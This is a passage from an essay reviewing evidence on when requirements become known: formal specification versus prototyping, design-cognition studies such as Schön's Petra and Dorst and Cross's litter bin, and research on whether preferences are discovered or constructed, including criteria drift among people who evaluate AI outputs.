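Stronger claims for writing specifications first usually involve formal methods, such as the modelling that exposed gaps in Nortel's specifications. In an experiment at British Aerospace, two teams specified the same security gateway, a device that decides whether a message may travel on an insecure line. The team using conventional methods asked the customer about 40 questions, while the team that also used a formal language asked about 60.

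Each team asked about 25 questions on what the gateway should do and about nine on design constraints. The formal team also asked roughly 19 questions about data and eight about exceptional conditions, while the conventional team asked four and three. Almost all of the formal team's extra questions were therefore about details that an ordinary description can leave out. The formal language added about 25 percent to the effort, and nobody reported whether it saved that much effort later in the project.

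Developers building an air-traffic information system for the UK Civil Aviation Authority specified some parts formally and others informally. During development, the two kinds of code needed about the same number of changes, 19.6 and 21.0 per thousand lines. After delivery, the formally specified parts needed 0.12 changes per module, compared with 0.27 for the informally specified parts.

The parts in this comparison also differed in function, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of formal specification. The part specified informally was the user interface, and the parts specified formally were the core application, the network and the code that coordinates simultaneous operations. Users see an interface all day, so it would probably have attracted more requests however its developers had specified it.

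The engineers of SHOLIS, a naval system that helps determine when a helicopter can safely operate from a ship, wrote a formal specification and proved that it was consistent. This work found 16 percent of all the faults with 2.5 percent of the effort, whereas testing individual pieces of code found about as many with 25 percent of the effort. But tests of the complete system still found more than a fifth of the faults, and most of those originated in the requirements.

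### A second pass through the problem

Projects have succeeded both by writing a specification first and by building a prototype first. Berry and Wing (1984), in *Specifying and Prototyping*, wondered whether the two methods succeed for the same reason. In both cases, the people who write the final program are working through the problem for the second time, and they have already run into most of the difficulties while producing the specification or prototype.

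Berry and Wing require the first pass to be rigorous, written in a formal language and checked by a computer, because people can easily gloss over a gap in an ordinary document, while a compiler is much less likely to let one through. By this standard, many documents that companies call specifications wouldn't count, and neither would a carelessly built prototype.

If Berry and Wing are right, people may need a rigorous first attempt at the problem to discover what they want, but not necessarily a running product. For example, someone writing a formal description of the clinic's booking page, with its 24-hour rule, would have to define what happens if a patient cancels at any moment before the appointment, and would soon have to ask the owner about the last few hours.

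Her answer might still be poor. Without having watched slots stay empty, she might choose 48 hours and then find that she was turning away patients with good excuses. A rigorous first pass can show her that she has a decision to make, but it can't give her the experience that would help her make it well. Similarly, the SHOLIS requirements had passed a demanding check and still contained errors that only the complete system exposed.

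Berry and Wing call their idea a conjecture. They drew it only from successful projects, and failed projects may have made a careful first pass just as often. They also point out that the UCLA experiment doesn't test it, because the specifying teams didn't have to use a formal language that a computer could check, and the prototyping teams never wrote a second, production-quality version. A proper test would give three groups of teams the same number of hours. One group would specify formally and then build, another would build the program twice, and the third would build it once and keep improving it. If the second pass is what matters, the first two groups should do about equally well and beat the third.

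### Late changes: how expensive, and how common?

Much of the case for writing requirements first depends on the claim that an error costs about 200 times as much to fix after release as it does during requirements work. Kwan and Berry take this figure from Boehm's 1981 textbook and don't test it. They use it to explain why an imaginary project runs late. The manager has ten months to deliver a system. In the third month, she panics because the requirements aren't finished and orders the team to start coding. The project takes fifteen months. Kwan and Berry say it would have finished on time with another month or two of requirements work, but that conclusion depends on Boehm's figure.

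A lower ratio would change the advice. Suppose correcting a requirement on paper takes half an hour. If a late correction takes 200 times as long, or 100 hours, an extra eight-hour day of questioning the client saves many times the hours it takes, even if it catches only one error. If a late correction takes five times as long, or two and a half hours, the extra day has to catch four errors to break even.

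One ratio probably doesn't fit every project. MacCormack and colleagues' study of internet firms found that many excellent projects made major changes late, and that their teams had designed the products to allow this. A manager at the search company AltaVista explained that its engineers put barriers between the parts of a program so that changing one wouldn't disturb the others, even at some loss of speed. A late change to a spacecraft or a signed contract is harder to make. In Weber and colleagues' case, a teacher's AI assistant could produce a new version of a report in minutes, so a factor of 200 would be hard to reach unless the faulty version had already done some harm.

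The ratio also applies only when someone could have caught the error early. That was possible with the clinic's Sunday closing but not with the waiting list.

How much the ratio matters depends on how many changes arrive late. Kwan and Berry describe a project at a Unisys software centre in Australia that was improving its requirements process. The staff recorded 77 changes: two during the requirements phase, 37 during design, 31 during coding and seven during integration testing. Kwan and Berry take the small number during integration testing as a sign that the process worked. But nearly nine out of ten changes came during design and coding, after the requirements phase had ended. It is also impossible to say whether 77 is a lot without knowing the size of the project.

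The closest comparable figures for spacecraft come from ten missions that the National Research Council discusses. Their mass requirements grew by an average of 43 percent and their power requirements by 42 percent. This growth shows how much early hardware plans can change, but not that anyone changed their mind about a mission's purpose.

Even teams that were supposed to finish one stage before starting the next often didn't. Zelkowitz (1988), in *Resource Utilization during Software Development*, analysed weekly activity records from 13 software projects at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center. Only 49 percent of the design work took place in the design phase. Another third took place during the coding phase, and about a sixth during testing. Some of this later design work was for modules the programmers hadn't reached earlier, so the figures don't measure how much requirements changed.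 But they make "specify first" a doubtful label for real projects. The Hewlett-Packard teams, with their incomplete specifications, worked in much the same way. Most of the commercial evidence therefore compares different mixtures of specifying and building, so we can learn little from it about teams that do only one of them.

### What student experiments and surveys can support

The UCLA experiment gives reasonable grounds for thinking that each method has its own strengths, but it can't establish how large they are. There are 35 ways to choose three teams out of seven, so even if the three prototyping teams had used fewer hours than all the others, chance alone would produce that result in one of every 35 experiments. The experimenters also compared the teams on many other measures, which makes it more likely that at least one differed by luck.

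The course also lasted only ten weeks, and nobody depended on the students' programs for real work, so the experiment couldn't detect requirements that appear after weeks of use.

MacCormack's surveys avoid this problem because they cover products that people bought and used. But the managers supplied the measurements of their own projects, often from memory. "Percentage of functionality" has no standard definition, and managers whose projects went well may remember showing them to customers earlier than they did. The independent ratings in the internet study help with this. Even so, an early prototype may be partly a result of the project going well, since a skilled team with a manageable product will have something to show sooner than a team in trouble.

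The Hewlett-Packard results need extra caution. MacCormack and colleagues started with twelve possible explanations for differences between projects and dropped those that didn't help the model. They also removed projects with extreme results, and the degrees of freedom they report imply that the final models used only about 20 of the 29 projects. With so many candidates for so few projects, some will fit by chance. The benefit of early customer feedback is more credible than the other findings because it appeared in both surveys, under different measures of success.

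None of these studies recorded what the clients could have said on the first day if asked. So even with the best result, the advantage of early feedback at the internet firms, we can't tell whether customers had been misunderstood or were still making up their minds. WD-Pic came closest to providing the evidence, with one customer and eleven dated versions of a manual. If Berry had marked each correction as something he already knew or had just decided, we could learn more about discovery from those versions than from all 58 questionnaires.

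## What do studies of designers show about when the problem gets defined?

Records of finished projects rarely show what anyone had in mind before the work began. Design researchers study this more directly by recording designers at work and asking them to think aloud. A recording can show the minute a new requirement first comes up and what the designer was looking at just before.

The people in these recordings are nearly always designers, not clients. They are working out what somebody else's brief should mean, and the client may already know about a requirement that is new to the designer. The theories that prompted the recordings try to explain why a brief leaves so much to work out.

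### Problems that arrive half-defined

In *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (1973), Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, asks what separates a logic puzzle from a task like designing a house. He lists six conditions for a *well-structured problem*. It has a definite test for a solution. The solver can represent every state from start to goal, the moves between states, and anything it learns about the problem. The solver can also predict accurately what its actions will do in the real world, and all of this takes a practical amount of computation. An *ill-structured problem* fails some of these conditions.

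Designing a house meets none of Simon's criteria for a well-structured problem. The client tells the architect the size of the family, the number of rooms and the budget, but even after further conversation the goals are "quite incompletely specified". The architect then splits the house into parts and thinks of more requirements while working on each one. When designing the heating, for example, the architect remembers, or looks up, that the system should keep the house at 70 degrees when it is five below zero outside. For the next hour or so, the architect has a well-structured problem. Simon concludes that the small problems within a design are well structured, even though the design as a whole is not.

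The architect notices the heating requirement late, but finding it doesn't require building anything, because it was already in the architect's memory or a handbook. Simon argues that collecting all such requirements at the start wouldn't remove the need to search for them, because a person can attend to very little at once. The architect would still have to pick out the relevant requirement when it was needed, but would search a longer brief instead of memory.

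Simon supports his account with a description of how the British Admiralty designed battleships. The First Sea Lord set the speed, range, guns and armour in general terms, and about fourteen departments then added requirements. Late in the process it usually became clear that these requirements conflicted, and the departments met to agree on compromises. Every department may have known exactly what it wanted, but nobody had settled how much of one thing to give up for another.

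Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, who taught planning and design at Berkeley, took a gloomier view in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning*, also from 1973. They called the problems of public policy *wicked*. These problems cannot be stated definitively, because the information needed to state them depends on which solution one has in mind. If poverty is due to a lack of skills, for example, a description of the problem has to include the schools. There is also no point at which the planners can say they have finished.

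Rittel and Webber also pointed out that a city can't build a motorway to see how it works and then easily remove it. If they are right, building such a project may reveal what people want only when it is too late to use the information. Much of their argument, though, is about groups whose members want different things. People in a town may fail to agree on a motorway even when each of them knows what they want.

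### Petra's school

Donald Schön, who studied how professionals think, took his main example from a teaching session of about twenty minutes. *Design as a Reflective Conversation with the Situation* (Schön, 1983) describes how a teacher reviewed the work of an architecture student, using the pseudonyms Quist and Petra. Petra had spent several weeks on an elementary school for a sloping site.

Petra had begun with six classrooms, which she found "too small in scale to do much with", so she joined them in pairs to make three L-shapes. Once she had drawn these, she noticed that she also liked having neighbouring grades next to each other and a space that felt like a "home base". But she got stuck because the building wouldn't fit the contours of the land.

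Quist laid tracing paper over Petra's drawing. He told her that the site was too irregular to give the building its shape, so she should impose a geometry, even an arbitrary one, and break it later if she had to. He then drew the three classrooms stepping down the slope. The ground fell by up to 15 feet across them, which allowed drops of about five feet between levels. That is about as tall as the children get, so he saw that the spaces at each step could be nooks. He extended a gallery that Petra had thought of as a passage, and it became the most important feature of the plan. A few minutes later he objected to one position for the administration block because it would ruin "the whole idea", an objection that would have made no sense before he drew the gallery.

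A designer makes a move, sees unintended consequences, and changes the next move in response. Schön calls this *reflection-in-action*. Sometimes the designer also changes the statement of the problem, which Schön calls *reframing*.

Schön and Wiggins (1992), in *Kinds of Seeing in Designing*, reexamined Petra's L-shapes and concluded that her intention had evolved as she drew. But she said the grouping of grades was "more what I wanted to do educationally anyway", so the drawing may only have reminded her of an old wish. It seems more likely that she discovered the home base while drawing. Schön and Wiggins suggest that, having noticed it, she might hesitate to make any change that spoiled it, so keeping it would become a new requirement. They admit that their evidence, a few sentences from one student, is slender.

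### Where Simon and Schön disagree

Simon thought that an architect alternates between solving small, well-structured problems and retrieving new goals and constraints from memory. He thought this required no special kind of thinking and expected computer programs to be able to do it too. Schön thought that designers have to construct the problem before they can search for a solution. Petra, a student, was trying to fit her building to the slope, and a more thorough search for a fit might have kept her stuck for another month. Her teacher, Quist, helped by giving her a different problem. In *Bringing Design to Software*, Schön describes reframing as a change to both the means and the ends.

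Simon's and Schön's accounts overlap. Simon's retrieval system also responds to what the architect sees in drawings and models, so a five-foot step could remind Quist of nooks he had seen elsewhere. Schön compares Quist to a chess master who has developed a feeling for certain positions. Schön and Wiggins also borrow Simon's point about limited mental capacity to explain why Petra couldn't consider every consequence before she drew.

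Simon also came to describe goals in a way that Schön could have accepted. In a passage quoted in Solving for Pattern's *Herbert Simon* (2013), he says of design goals that "their function is to motivate activity which in turn will generate new goals," a view he calls paradoxical but perhaps realistic. Chua (2015), in *Design Without Final Goals*, reads Simon as welcoming unintended consequences, which designers can then adopt as new final goals.

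The remaining disagreement matters to anyone writing a brief. If Simon's 1973 account is right, most late requirements already exist in a memory, a handbook or a colleague's head, and better questioning would uncover many of them earlier. If Schön is right, some requirements depend on a particular design. No one could have asked for nooks between the classrooms until someone had put three classrooms on that slope. But Petra could have said on the first day that small children like small places. As with the clinic's booking page, it may have been possible to state the purpose long before the detail.

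### Nine designers and a litter bin

Researchers usually test such claims with *protocol analysis*. Participants think aloud while they work, and researchers transcribe the recording, cut it into short segments and assign each segment to a category, such as "states a requirement" or "proposes a solution". They can then count the segments in each category and see which categories tend to follow which. Simon and the psychologist K. Anders Ericsson wrote the standard book on the method.

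Designers who think aloud as they work have little chance to revise their account afterwards, which is the method's great advantage. But people don't voice everything they think, and having to talk may change how they work. Cross, who reviewed what such studies had found about design, warns that the method has severe limitations.

For *Creativity in the design process*, Dorst and Cross (2001) recorded nine industrial designers with five to twenty years' experience. Each had two and a half hours to design a litter disposal system for a new Dutch train. When a designer asked about a topic such as materials, the client's views or a survey of passengers, an experimenter handed over a prepared information sheet on it. Five design teachers later scored the nine concepts from 1 to 10.

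The third designer arrived at a new goal in several steps. In the 26th minute he thought of replacing the bins with a hole in the floor. He asked whether this was outside the assignment, and said he liked to manipulate assignments because they were often too narrow. Then he realised that trains already had a disposal system, the toilets. He asked how those worked and learned that they were holes that opened onto the track. This shocked him, and he made it his goal to change that as well. He began designing a container that would suck in litter and compress it. After some sketching, he asked to confer with the railway about his interpretation of the job.

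Nobody had given the designer the goal of keeping waste off the track. He arrived at it because his own half-serious idea led him to ask a question that the brief didn't raise. The goal was a discovery for him, but it is hard to say whether it was one for the railway, whose managers presumably knew how their toilets emptied and may have been content with it. The experiment couldn't settle this because the client existed only as a set of documents, so there was nobody whose wishes could develop.

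The judges gave this designer the highest score for creativity (7.6) and the second-highest overall (6.6). The fourth designer had the highest overall score (7.0) and changed the problem in a more ordinary way. In the 20th minute he noticed that the brief said "system" and concluded that he also had to get the litter out of the train. Later he decided to keep the existing method of emptying the bins, and he dropped an idea for building the bin into a seat "because of time pressure". These cuts changed the problem he was solving, but they reflect his two-and-a-half-hour limit rather than what anyone wanted.

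All nine designers also had the idea of collecting newspapers separately. Dorst and Cross use this to illustrate *co-evolution*, Maher and colleagues' 1996 model in which designers develop the problem and the solution together. The designers first noticed that newspapers made up 40 percent of the contents of the bins, that passengers left them on luggage racks, that the cleaners complained about them, and that the railway was thinking about recycling. These related facts gave them the idea of a separate holder. They then redefined the problem, since a bin no longer had to take newspapers, and checked the new version against their earlier ideas. Then they adjusted the holder. Some added a rack to each bin, while another put one at the end of every compartment.

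All nine designers thought the idea was original, but all 21 design students in the researchers' earlier sample had it too. Since all thirty people reached the same idea from the same sheets, a careful reader of those sheets could have written "collect newspapers separately" into the brief. The designers' feeling of discovery is therefore poor evidence that the requirement could not have been identified beforehand.

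### An architect's sketches and a lift controller

Sketching might lead designers to requirements they could not find by reading the brief. Suwa, Gero and Purcell tested this with one practising architect in *Unexpected discoveries and S-invention of design requirements* (2000). They looked for two kinds of event. In an *unexpected discovery*, the architect noticed a feature of the sketch that he hadn't intended when he drew it, such as the shape of the gap between two buildings. In an *S-invention*, short for "situated invention", he came up with a new design issue or requirement in response to the current situation.

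New requirements tended to follow unexpected discoveries, and further discoveries were more likely after new requirements, presumably because the requirements gave the architect something else to look for. Suwa and colleagues take this as evidence for co-evolution. The order of events suggests that one caused the other but doesn't prove it, since an architect who is concentrating hard might both notice more and invent more requirements in the same few minutes. Even so, the study supports Schön more strongly than Petra's session does, because the researchers defined the events and checked how they were related instead of interpreting one striking conversation.

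Raymonde Guindon's *Designing the Design Process* (1990) found a similar pattern among software designers, who don't have slopes and gaps to look at. She asked experienced designers to think aloud while they designed the logic for controlling a group of lifts. The textbook method was to work top-down, from the requirements to the overall structure and then to the details. But the designers kept departing from this order when they recognised a partial solution to some low-level detail. They would work on it at once, infer a new requirement from it, and then go back to revise the general plan.

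Guindon argued that these jumps suit a problem whose requirements are incomplete, and are not a lapse in discipline. For example, a designer working out how one lift should answer a call may wonder whether the nearest lift should still answer if it is full. The brief doesn't cover this, and the designer found the gap by thinking about a detail, without running a program. But the designer's answer is only a guess at what the building's owner would want.

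### How strong is the evidence for co-evolution?

Dorst and Cross had nine participants, and Suwa and colleagues had one. Chakrabarti, Morgenstern and Knaab (2004), in *Identification and application of requirements and their impact on the design process*, followed four. Studies this small can show that experienced designers sometimes define a problem by trying to solve it, but not how often this happens or how many late requirements a good interview would have caught.

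Dorst and Cross also influenced the result by writing information sheets with what they call natural amounts of vagueness and inconsistency. They then observed that designers interpreted the assignment in different ways. Real clients are vague too, but the experimenters chose how vague to be, so the amount of reinterpretation can't be generalized to other work. A better test would give half the designers a complete and consistent brief and measure how much they still redefined the problem.

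Studies of real projects avoid this difficulty. In *Collaborative Problem-solution Co-evolution in Creative Design*, Wiltschnig, Christensen and Ball (2013) studied a professional design team and found regular episodes of co-evolution, in which the team moved between problem and solution in both directions. The team leader often started these episodes. Leaders may notice more, but they may also be the only people who feel entitled to change the assignment. In that case, a junior designer could see a gap in the requirements and say nothing, and the recording would miss it.

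The most serious worry is that a coding scheme may find co-evolution in any design session. All designers talk sometimes about the problem and sometimes about solutions, so a transcript will always contain switches between the two. To count these switches as evidence of co-evolution, researchers need to show that a solution changed the problem, and they should say in advance what a session without co-evolution would look like. Dorst and Cross say that their observations confirm the model, but they report no coding scheme for co-evolution and no counts, so it would be fairer to say that the observations illustrate it.

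Reviewers disagree about how much these studies have established. Ball and Christensen (2019), in *Advancing an Understanding of Design Cognition and Design Metacognition*, find the results of design studies highly consistent and count co-evolution among the strategies with good evidence. Crilly (2021), in *The Evolution of "Co-evolution" (Part I)*, finds that researchers use the term for a range of distinct concepts and that it had not been critically reviewed. Both could be right, because studies can agree that co-evolution is common while counting different things. One study might count the fourth designer dropping his seat idea, while another might count only new goals like the third designer's.

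I would put most weight on the narrow finding common to Suwa, Guindon and the industrial team, that working on a concrete proposal raises questions that were not in the brief.

### The cost of an early solution

A concrete proposal can also stop people from asking questions. Psychologists call this *design fixation*. In the best-known experiments, which David Jansson and Steven Smith published in 1991, designers who saw an example solution before they started included more of its features, even its flaws, in their own designs than designers who had not seen it. Ball and Christensen count fixation, like co-evolution, among the well-supported findings about designers.

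This complicates Quist's advice to begin with an arbitrary geometry and break it open later. Petra had already begun with a discipline of her own, fitting the building to the slope, but after several weeks she hadn't broken it open, and it took another person with a fresh sheet of tracing paper to do so. Simon similarly noticed that an architect who designs the façade before the floor plan will end up with a different house from one who starts with the rooms. The requirements that come up along the way will probably differ too.

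In the clinic, an agent's first booking page might show a calendar of fixed half-hour slots. The owner could spend weeks improving the calendar and discovering real requirements, but never consider whether some patients would be better off with a walk-in hour. She would seem to be getting closer to what she wanted, even though every requirement she found assumed the calendar.

*A Solution Oriented Approach to Requirement Identification* (Chakrabarti, 2005) notes that designers generate solutions even while they are trying to understand the problem. Ideally, the paper says, requirements would assume no solution, because that leaves designers the most room for new and better ideas. But it also notes that the right requirements are hard to predict, as the number of failed products suggests. Sketching several quite different solutions is a plausible compromise, since each raises its own questions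 and none limits the others.

### Does a sketch count as implementation?

Schön observes that designers sometimes make the final product but more often make a plan or image of something for others to build. Quist changed the school's layout several times in twenty minutes by drawing it. His drawing served as a prototype for finding requirements, although it wasn't an implementation in the sense of building the school.

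These studies support the claim that people often need to have a specific proposal in front of them before they know what they want. The proposal might be a drawing, a description of one lift answering one call, or an idea about a hole in the floor. A client and a designer can work through many such proposals before anyone starts building, so the studies don't show that people must build something first.

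How much designers learn this way depends on what the proposal can show. Simon points out that a model reveals relations between the parts of a building that the architect can't see in the plans, but even a model falls well short of predicting the real building. Frank Lloyd Wright's roofs often leaked, and nobody predicted what New York's air would do to the colour of the Seagram Building. Quist's drawing could show that a nook was the right height for a child, but the school would have to be built before anyone could find out whether children would sit in the nook, or whether teachers would want it blocked off because they couldn't see who was inside.

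## When people change their minds on seeing a result, do they discover a preference or form one?

A sketch or a first version can lead people to consider a question nobody had asked, and their answer may reflect a preference they already had or one they formed on seeing it. The clinic owner may always have been disposed to like waiting lists, or she may have started wanting one when she saw the button on her booking page. Economists and psychologists have argued about such cases for decades, mostly with examples about gambles and shopping.

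### Discovered, constructed and inherent preferences

The economist Charles Plott proposed the *discovered preference hypothesis* in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). He held that people have stable, coherent preferences but make mistakes when a task is unfamiliar. With experience, feedback and a good reason to care about the outcome, they settle on choices that reflect those preferences. Plott knew that the evidence was mixed. Ten years earlier, in *Rational Choice in Experimental Markets*, he had conceded that direct tests can reject the theory of rational behaviour, but he kept the theory because no alternative accomplished as much.

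The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic thought that people often construct a preference when asked for one, rather than report one they already had. In their view, people build it partly from whatever the question makes prominent, so the order of the options and the examples shown help to produce the answer.

Itamar Simonson, a marketing researcher who had documented many such effects, argued in 2008 that this view had gone too far. He argued that people have *inherent preferences*, dispositions that can stay inactive until they encounter something that suits them. Someone could be disposed to love a style of music that nobody has composed yet. If Simonson is right, the clinic owner could have discovered that she wanted a waiting list, even though she could never have described it beforehand.

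As Sugden (2024) recounts in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman objected that Plott's method used psychology only to explain mistakes and treated rational choices as self-explanatory. Kahneman compared this with the study of vision. People overestimate distances in fog, which shows that they use blur to judge distance in general. By the same reasoning, whatever sways a beginner's choices may still influence an expert's.

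### Gambles, keyboards and a loud noise

Lichtenstein and Slovic's best-known evidence, first published in 1971, is the *preference reversal*. Suppose one gamble offers a 95 percent chance of winning $4 and another offers a 30 percent chance of winning $13. On average they pay almost the same, $3.80 and $3.90. Given such a pair, many people choose the safer gamble but demand a higher price for selling the riskier one. No single ranking of the two gambles can produce both answers. Plott and David Grether tried to eliminate the effect with real payments and other controls, and reported in 1979 that it persisted.

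A defender of discovered preferences can reply that one of the two answers is a mistake. Braga and Starmer (2005) discuss this view of anomalies as errors in what people state in *Preference Anomalies, Preference Elicitation and the Discovered Preference Hypothesis*, and distinguish learning how a procedure works from learning one's own tastes. Some evidence favours Plott. In a 2006 experiment by van de Kuilen and Wakker, practice alone didn't reduce a well-known inconsistency in choices between gambles, but practice with feedback did. But Sugden and several colleagues found that inconsistencies often survived repeated experience with real money at stake.

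Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, looked for preferences that were arbitrary at the start and orderly afterwards. They showed 55 MBA students six products, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories. The students said whether they would buy each one at a price in dollars equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then stated the most they would pay. Either answer could lead to a real purchase. Students with numbers in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered $16. Yet nearly all the students valued the keyboard more than a trackball.

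In a second experiment, 132 people heard a 30-second scream through headphones. The experimenters asked some of them whether they would listen again for 10 cents, asked others about 50 cents, and mentioned no price to the rest. Everyone then named the payment they would need to hear the noise for 10, 30 or 60 seconds. The average was about 60 cents among those asked about 50 cents, 40 cents among those asked about 10 cents, and 44 cents among those given no price. They had all just heard the noise, so they weren't guessing what it would be like.

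Ariely and colleagues suggest that people often have a range of acceptable prices. A price outside the range is easy to accept or reject. Within the range, something irrelevant can tip the decision, which then becomes a precedent for later ones. The clinic owner might similarly reject one hour's notice and a week's notice but have no view on anything between 12 and 48 hours. If the page suggests 24, she may accept it and later ask for 48 hours' notice for double-length appointments. Her requests would look like a considered policy, even though they started from the page's suggestion.

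Attempts to repeat these experiments have had mixed results. Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014), in *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer*, reran the noise experiment and found a difference of about 29 percent between the high and low prices, roughly half the original effect and small enough to be due to chance. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2013), in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, replied that the rerun was too imprecise to count as a failed replication, because its results were compatible with no effect and with one larger than the original. Nearly half of the payments people named were 10 cents or less, which left little room for a low price to reduce them.

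The shopping experiment has a similar record. Collins's *Replicating anchoring effects* quotes a study by Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis that found very weak effects for ordinary goods and none for lotteries. But Simonsohn and colleagues report that one of them successfully repeats the experiment with a class each year, and that another team repeated it with real decisions. An irrelevant number can probably change what people say they would pay, but nobody can predict by how much.

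### Defending a choice one didn't make

Petter Johansson and Lars Hall asked people to choose between pairs of faces, secretly swapped some of the choices, and asked for reasons. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports that participants noticed only 13 percent of the swaps at the time, and that many confidently explained why they had chosen a face they had rejected. This effect is called *choice blindness*. In studies of moral and political attitudes, people noticed between a third and a half of the swaps.

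Wu repeated the test with 50 people who compared answers written by AI, the kind of comparison companies use to train AI models. On four trials per person, Wu showed participants the answer they had rejected, told them they had selected it, and asked for their reasons. Participants noticed 9 percent of the 200 swaps. One had chosen an answer explaining why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the other answer as "specific and accurate" although it said Lucifer was a planet.

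These results don't show that the participants had no preferences. They may not have cared much which of two unfamiliar answers was better, and they could no longer see the answers side by side. Some may also have noticed the swaps and said nothing, since nine people who had objected to none of them later described the trick.

Choice blindness is better evidence of influence when the swap affects what people do next. Wu cites one study in which swapping people's choices between faces affected their later choices, and another in which reversing people's answers to political questions shifted their voting intentions. A coding agent could accidentally have a similar effect. If its summary wrongly says that the clinic owner asked for 48 hours' notice, she might find good reasons for 48 hours and keep it.

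### Criteria drift

People who judge AI outputs often revise their standards as they go. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, called this *criteria drift*. They built EvalGen, a tool that helps developers write automatic checks for AI outputs, and tried it with nine developers who had deployed language models. The developers checked how well a model extracted entities, such as companies, from tweets. They could accept criteria that an AI model suggested, write their own, or grade some outputs first. They graded outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen chose the checks that best matched their grades.

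The developers needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they worked out those criteria by grading. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria after seeing kinds of bad output they hadn't expected. The same five also reinterpreted existing criteria. Two of them, for example, had required every extracted entity to be a proper noun, but after seeing many outputs that broke this rule, they wanted to require it only of most entities. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," said another participant, who was unsure how to treat hashtags.

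New criteria and reinterpreted criteria may have different causes. A developer who objects to an unforeseen mistake may be applying a standard she already had, much as the clinic owner recognised an open Sunday as wrong. Relaxing "all" to "most" is harder to explain. The developers may have realised that they never minded an occasional common noun, or they may have lowered their standard to match what the model could do.

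Shown the hashtag #Nike, one participant didn't want Nike extracted at all, while another wanted the name without the symbol. Their disagreement suggests that they brought some views of their own rather than taking all their criteria from the outputs. But eight of the nine participants also said the AI's suggested criteria reflected what they wanted. They may have recognised their own wishes, or adopted the suggestions in the way Ram and colleagues warn about.

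Shankar and colleagues conclude that people cannot fully determine their criteria before judging outputs. They compare this to a court of law, where new cases keep coming and the standards never fully settle. That is a strong conclusion to draw from short sessions with nine people. The researchers also supplied the task, so participants had to decide what counted as a good result for a job that wasn't theirs. Someone checking outputs for her own product might have started with firmer criteria.

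In a later study, *EvalAssist* (Ashktorab, Johnson and colleagues, 2025), 15 practitioners refined their criteria over 131 evaluations with the help of an AI judge. Some made a criterion more specific or more general. Others changed their own judgement of the output, so even the human verdicts that a criterion is supposed to match can change.

### Is the drift genuine?

*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2026) separated what people wanted before seeing any outputs from what they added afterwards. The study recruited five dietitians, five mathematics teachers, and ten people who had used services like theirs. Each participant read a request, such as one for weight-loss advice, and wrote criteria for a good answer. They then read three AI answers and revised or added to their criteria.

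Some additions responded to mistakes. After an answer recommended the paleo diet and carb cycling, one dietitian added that answers should include neither. Dietitians in the study often named diets to avoid before they saw any answers, so the dietitian seems to have been applying an existing standard to a new case.

Other added criteria matched features of the answers people had seen. The dietitians and teachers wrote no criteria about visual formatting before seeing any answers, but afterwards the dietitians wrote an average of 1.4 and the teachers 1.8. Lay users had often asked for clear headings and lists from the start, but the experts did so only after seeing well-organised answers. The experts also added criteria about an encouraging tone, which some of the answers had. Szymanski and colleagues therefore ask how much of this is genuine drift and how much is "overfitting", the machine-learning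 term for fitting the examples at hand too closely. They can't tell from this study because everyone saw the same answers. The dietitians might have asked for bulleted lists after seeing any set of answers, or only after seeing a good list.

Some changes in judgement may be inconsistency rather than discovery or influence. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, asked 63 researchers to rate the same research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart. The average rating rose by only 0.44 points out of 10, which could be chance. Individual ratings varied so much that only a change of about 4.4 points would be strong evidence that a person's view had changed. The relative importance participants gave to qualities such as originality and clarity stayed stable. Despite the paper's title, this looks more like inconsistency than a steady drift.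 A clinic owner who asks for 24 hours' notice one week and 36 the next may be giving two rough answers without having changed their mind.

The evidence of a real shift is better over longer periods. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed AI models. They used only models that had not changed. For fourteen pairs of models that visitors judged often in both 2023 and 2024, visitors rated both answers bad in 15.5 percent of votes in 2023 and 23.3 percent in 2024. The better model's share of the remaining votes showed no trend in 2024. Like Ariely's shoppers, the voters were consistent about which option was better while their absolute judgements changed.

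The same voters became harsher over time, so a change in who was voting can't fully explain the result. Chen and colleagues point out that a voter may become harsher because she expects more from any AI model, or because she looks more closely and notices flaws she would always have minded. Higher expectations are a change in what she wants, and noticing more flaws is closer to discovery, but the votes don't show which happened.

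Chen and colleagues also tested whether seeing a stronger model in one comparison made a visitor's next vote harsher, and found that it didn't. The website chose which models each visitor saw. If other people's progress with AI raised these voters' standards, it apparently did so gradually.

### Do people who start from different results converge?

In cases like the clinic's booking page, one way to tell whether people discovered a preference or were influenced by the result they saw is to show different people different first results and see whether they end up agreeing.

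Tufano (2008), in *Are 'True' Preferences Revealed in Repeated Markets?*, ran an experiment of this kind with 200 students in 32 markets. After tasting a sample, the students named the lowest payment they would accept to drink 60 ml of vinegar mixed with Lucozade, a soft drink. The middle figure in each market became the price, and everyone who had asked for less drank the mixture and received that price. Each market ran for six rounds.

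Tufano had assigned the students to markets at random, and one student's dislike of the drink did not affect another's. If practice uncovers existing preferences, the average payment should have stayed similar across markets. In the first round, differences between markets accounted for 17 percent of the variation in the students' figures, about what chance would produce. By the sixth round they accounted for 57 percent, as the students had moved towards the prices in their own market and the markets had diverged.

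Tufano had also tried to make prices differ between the markets by mentioning arbitrary prices at the start, as Ariely and colleagues had done, but this had no significant effect. The prices instead diverged because of accidental differences in the early rounds. Still, six rounds may be too few for people to discover much about their preferences, and some students may have treated the market price as a hint about what was fair. An experiment by Braga and colleagues found no significant shift towards the market price.

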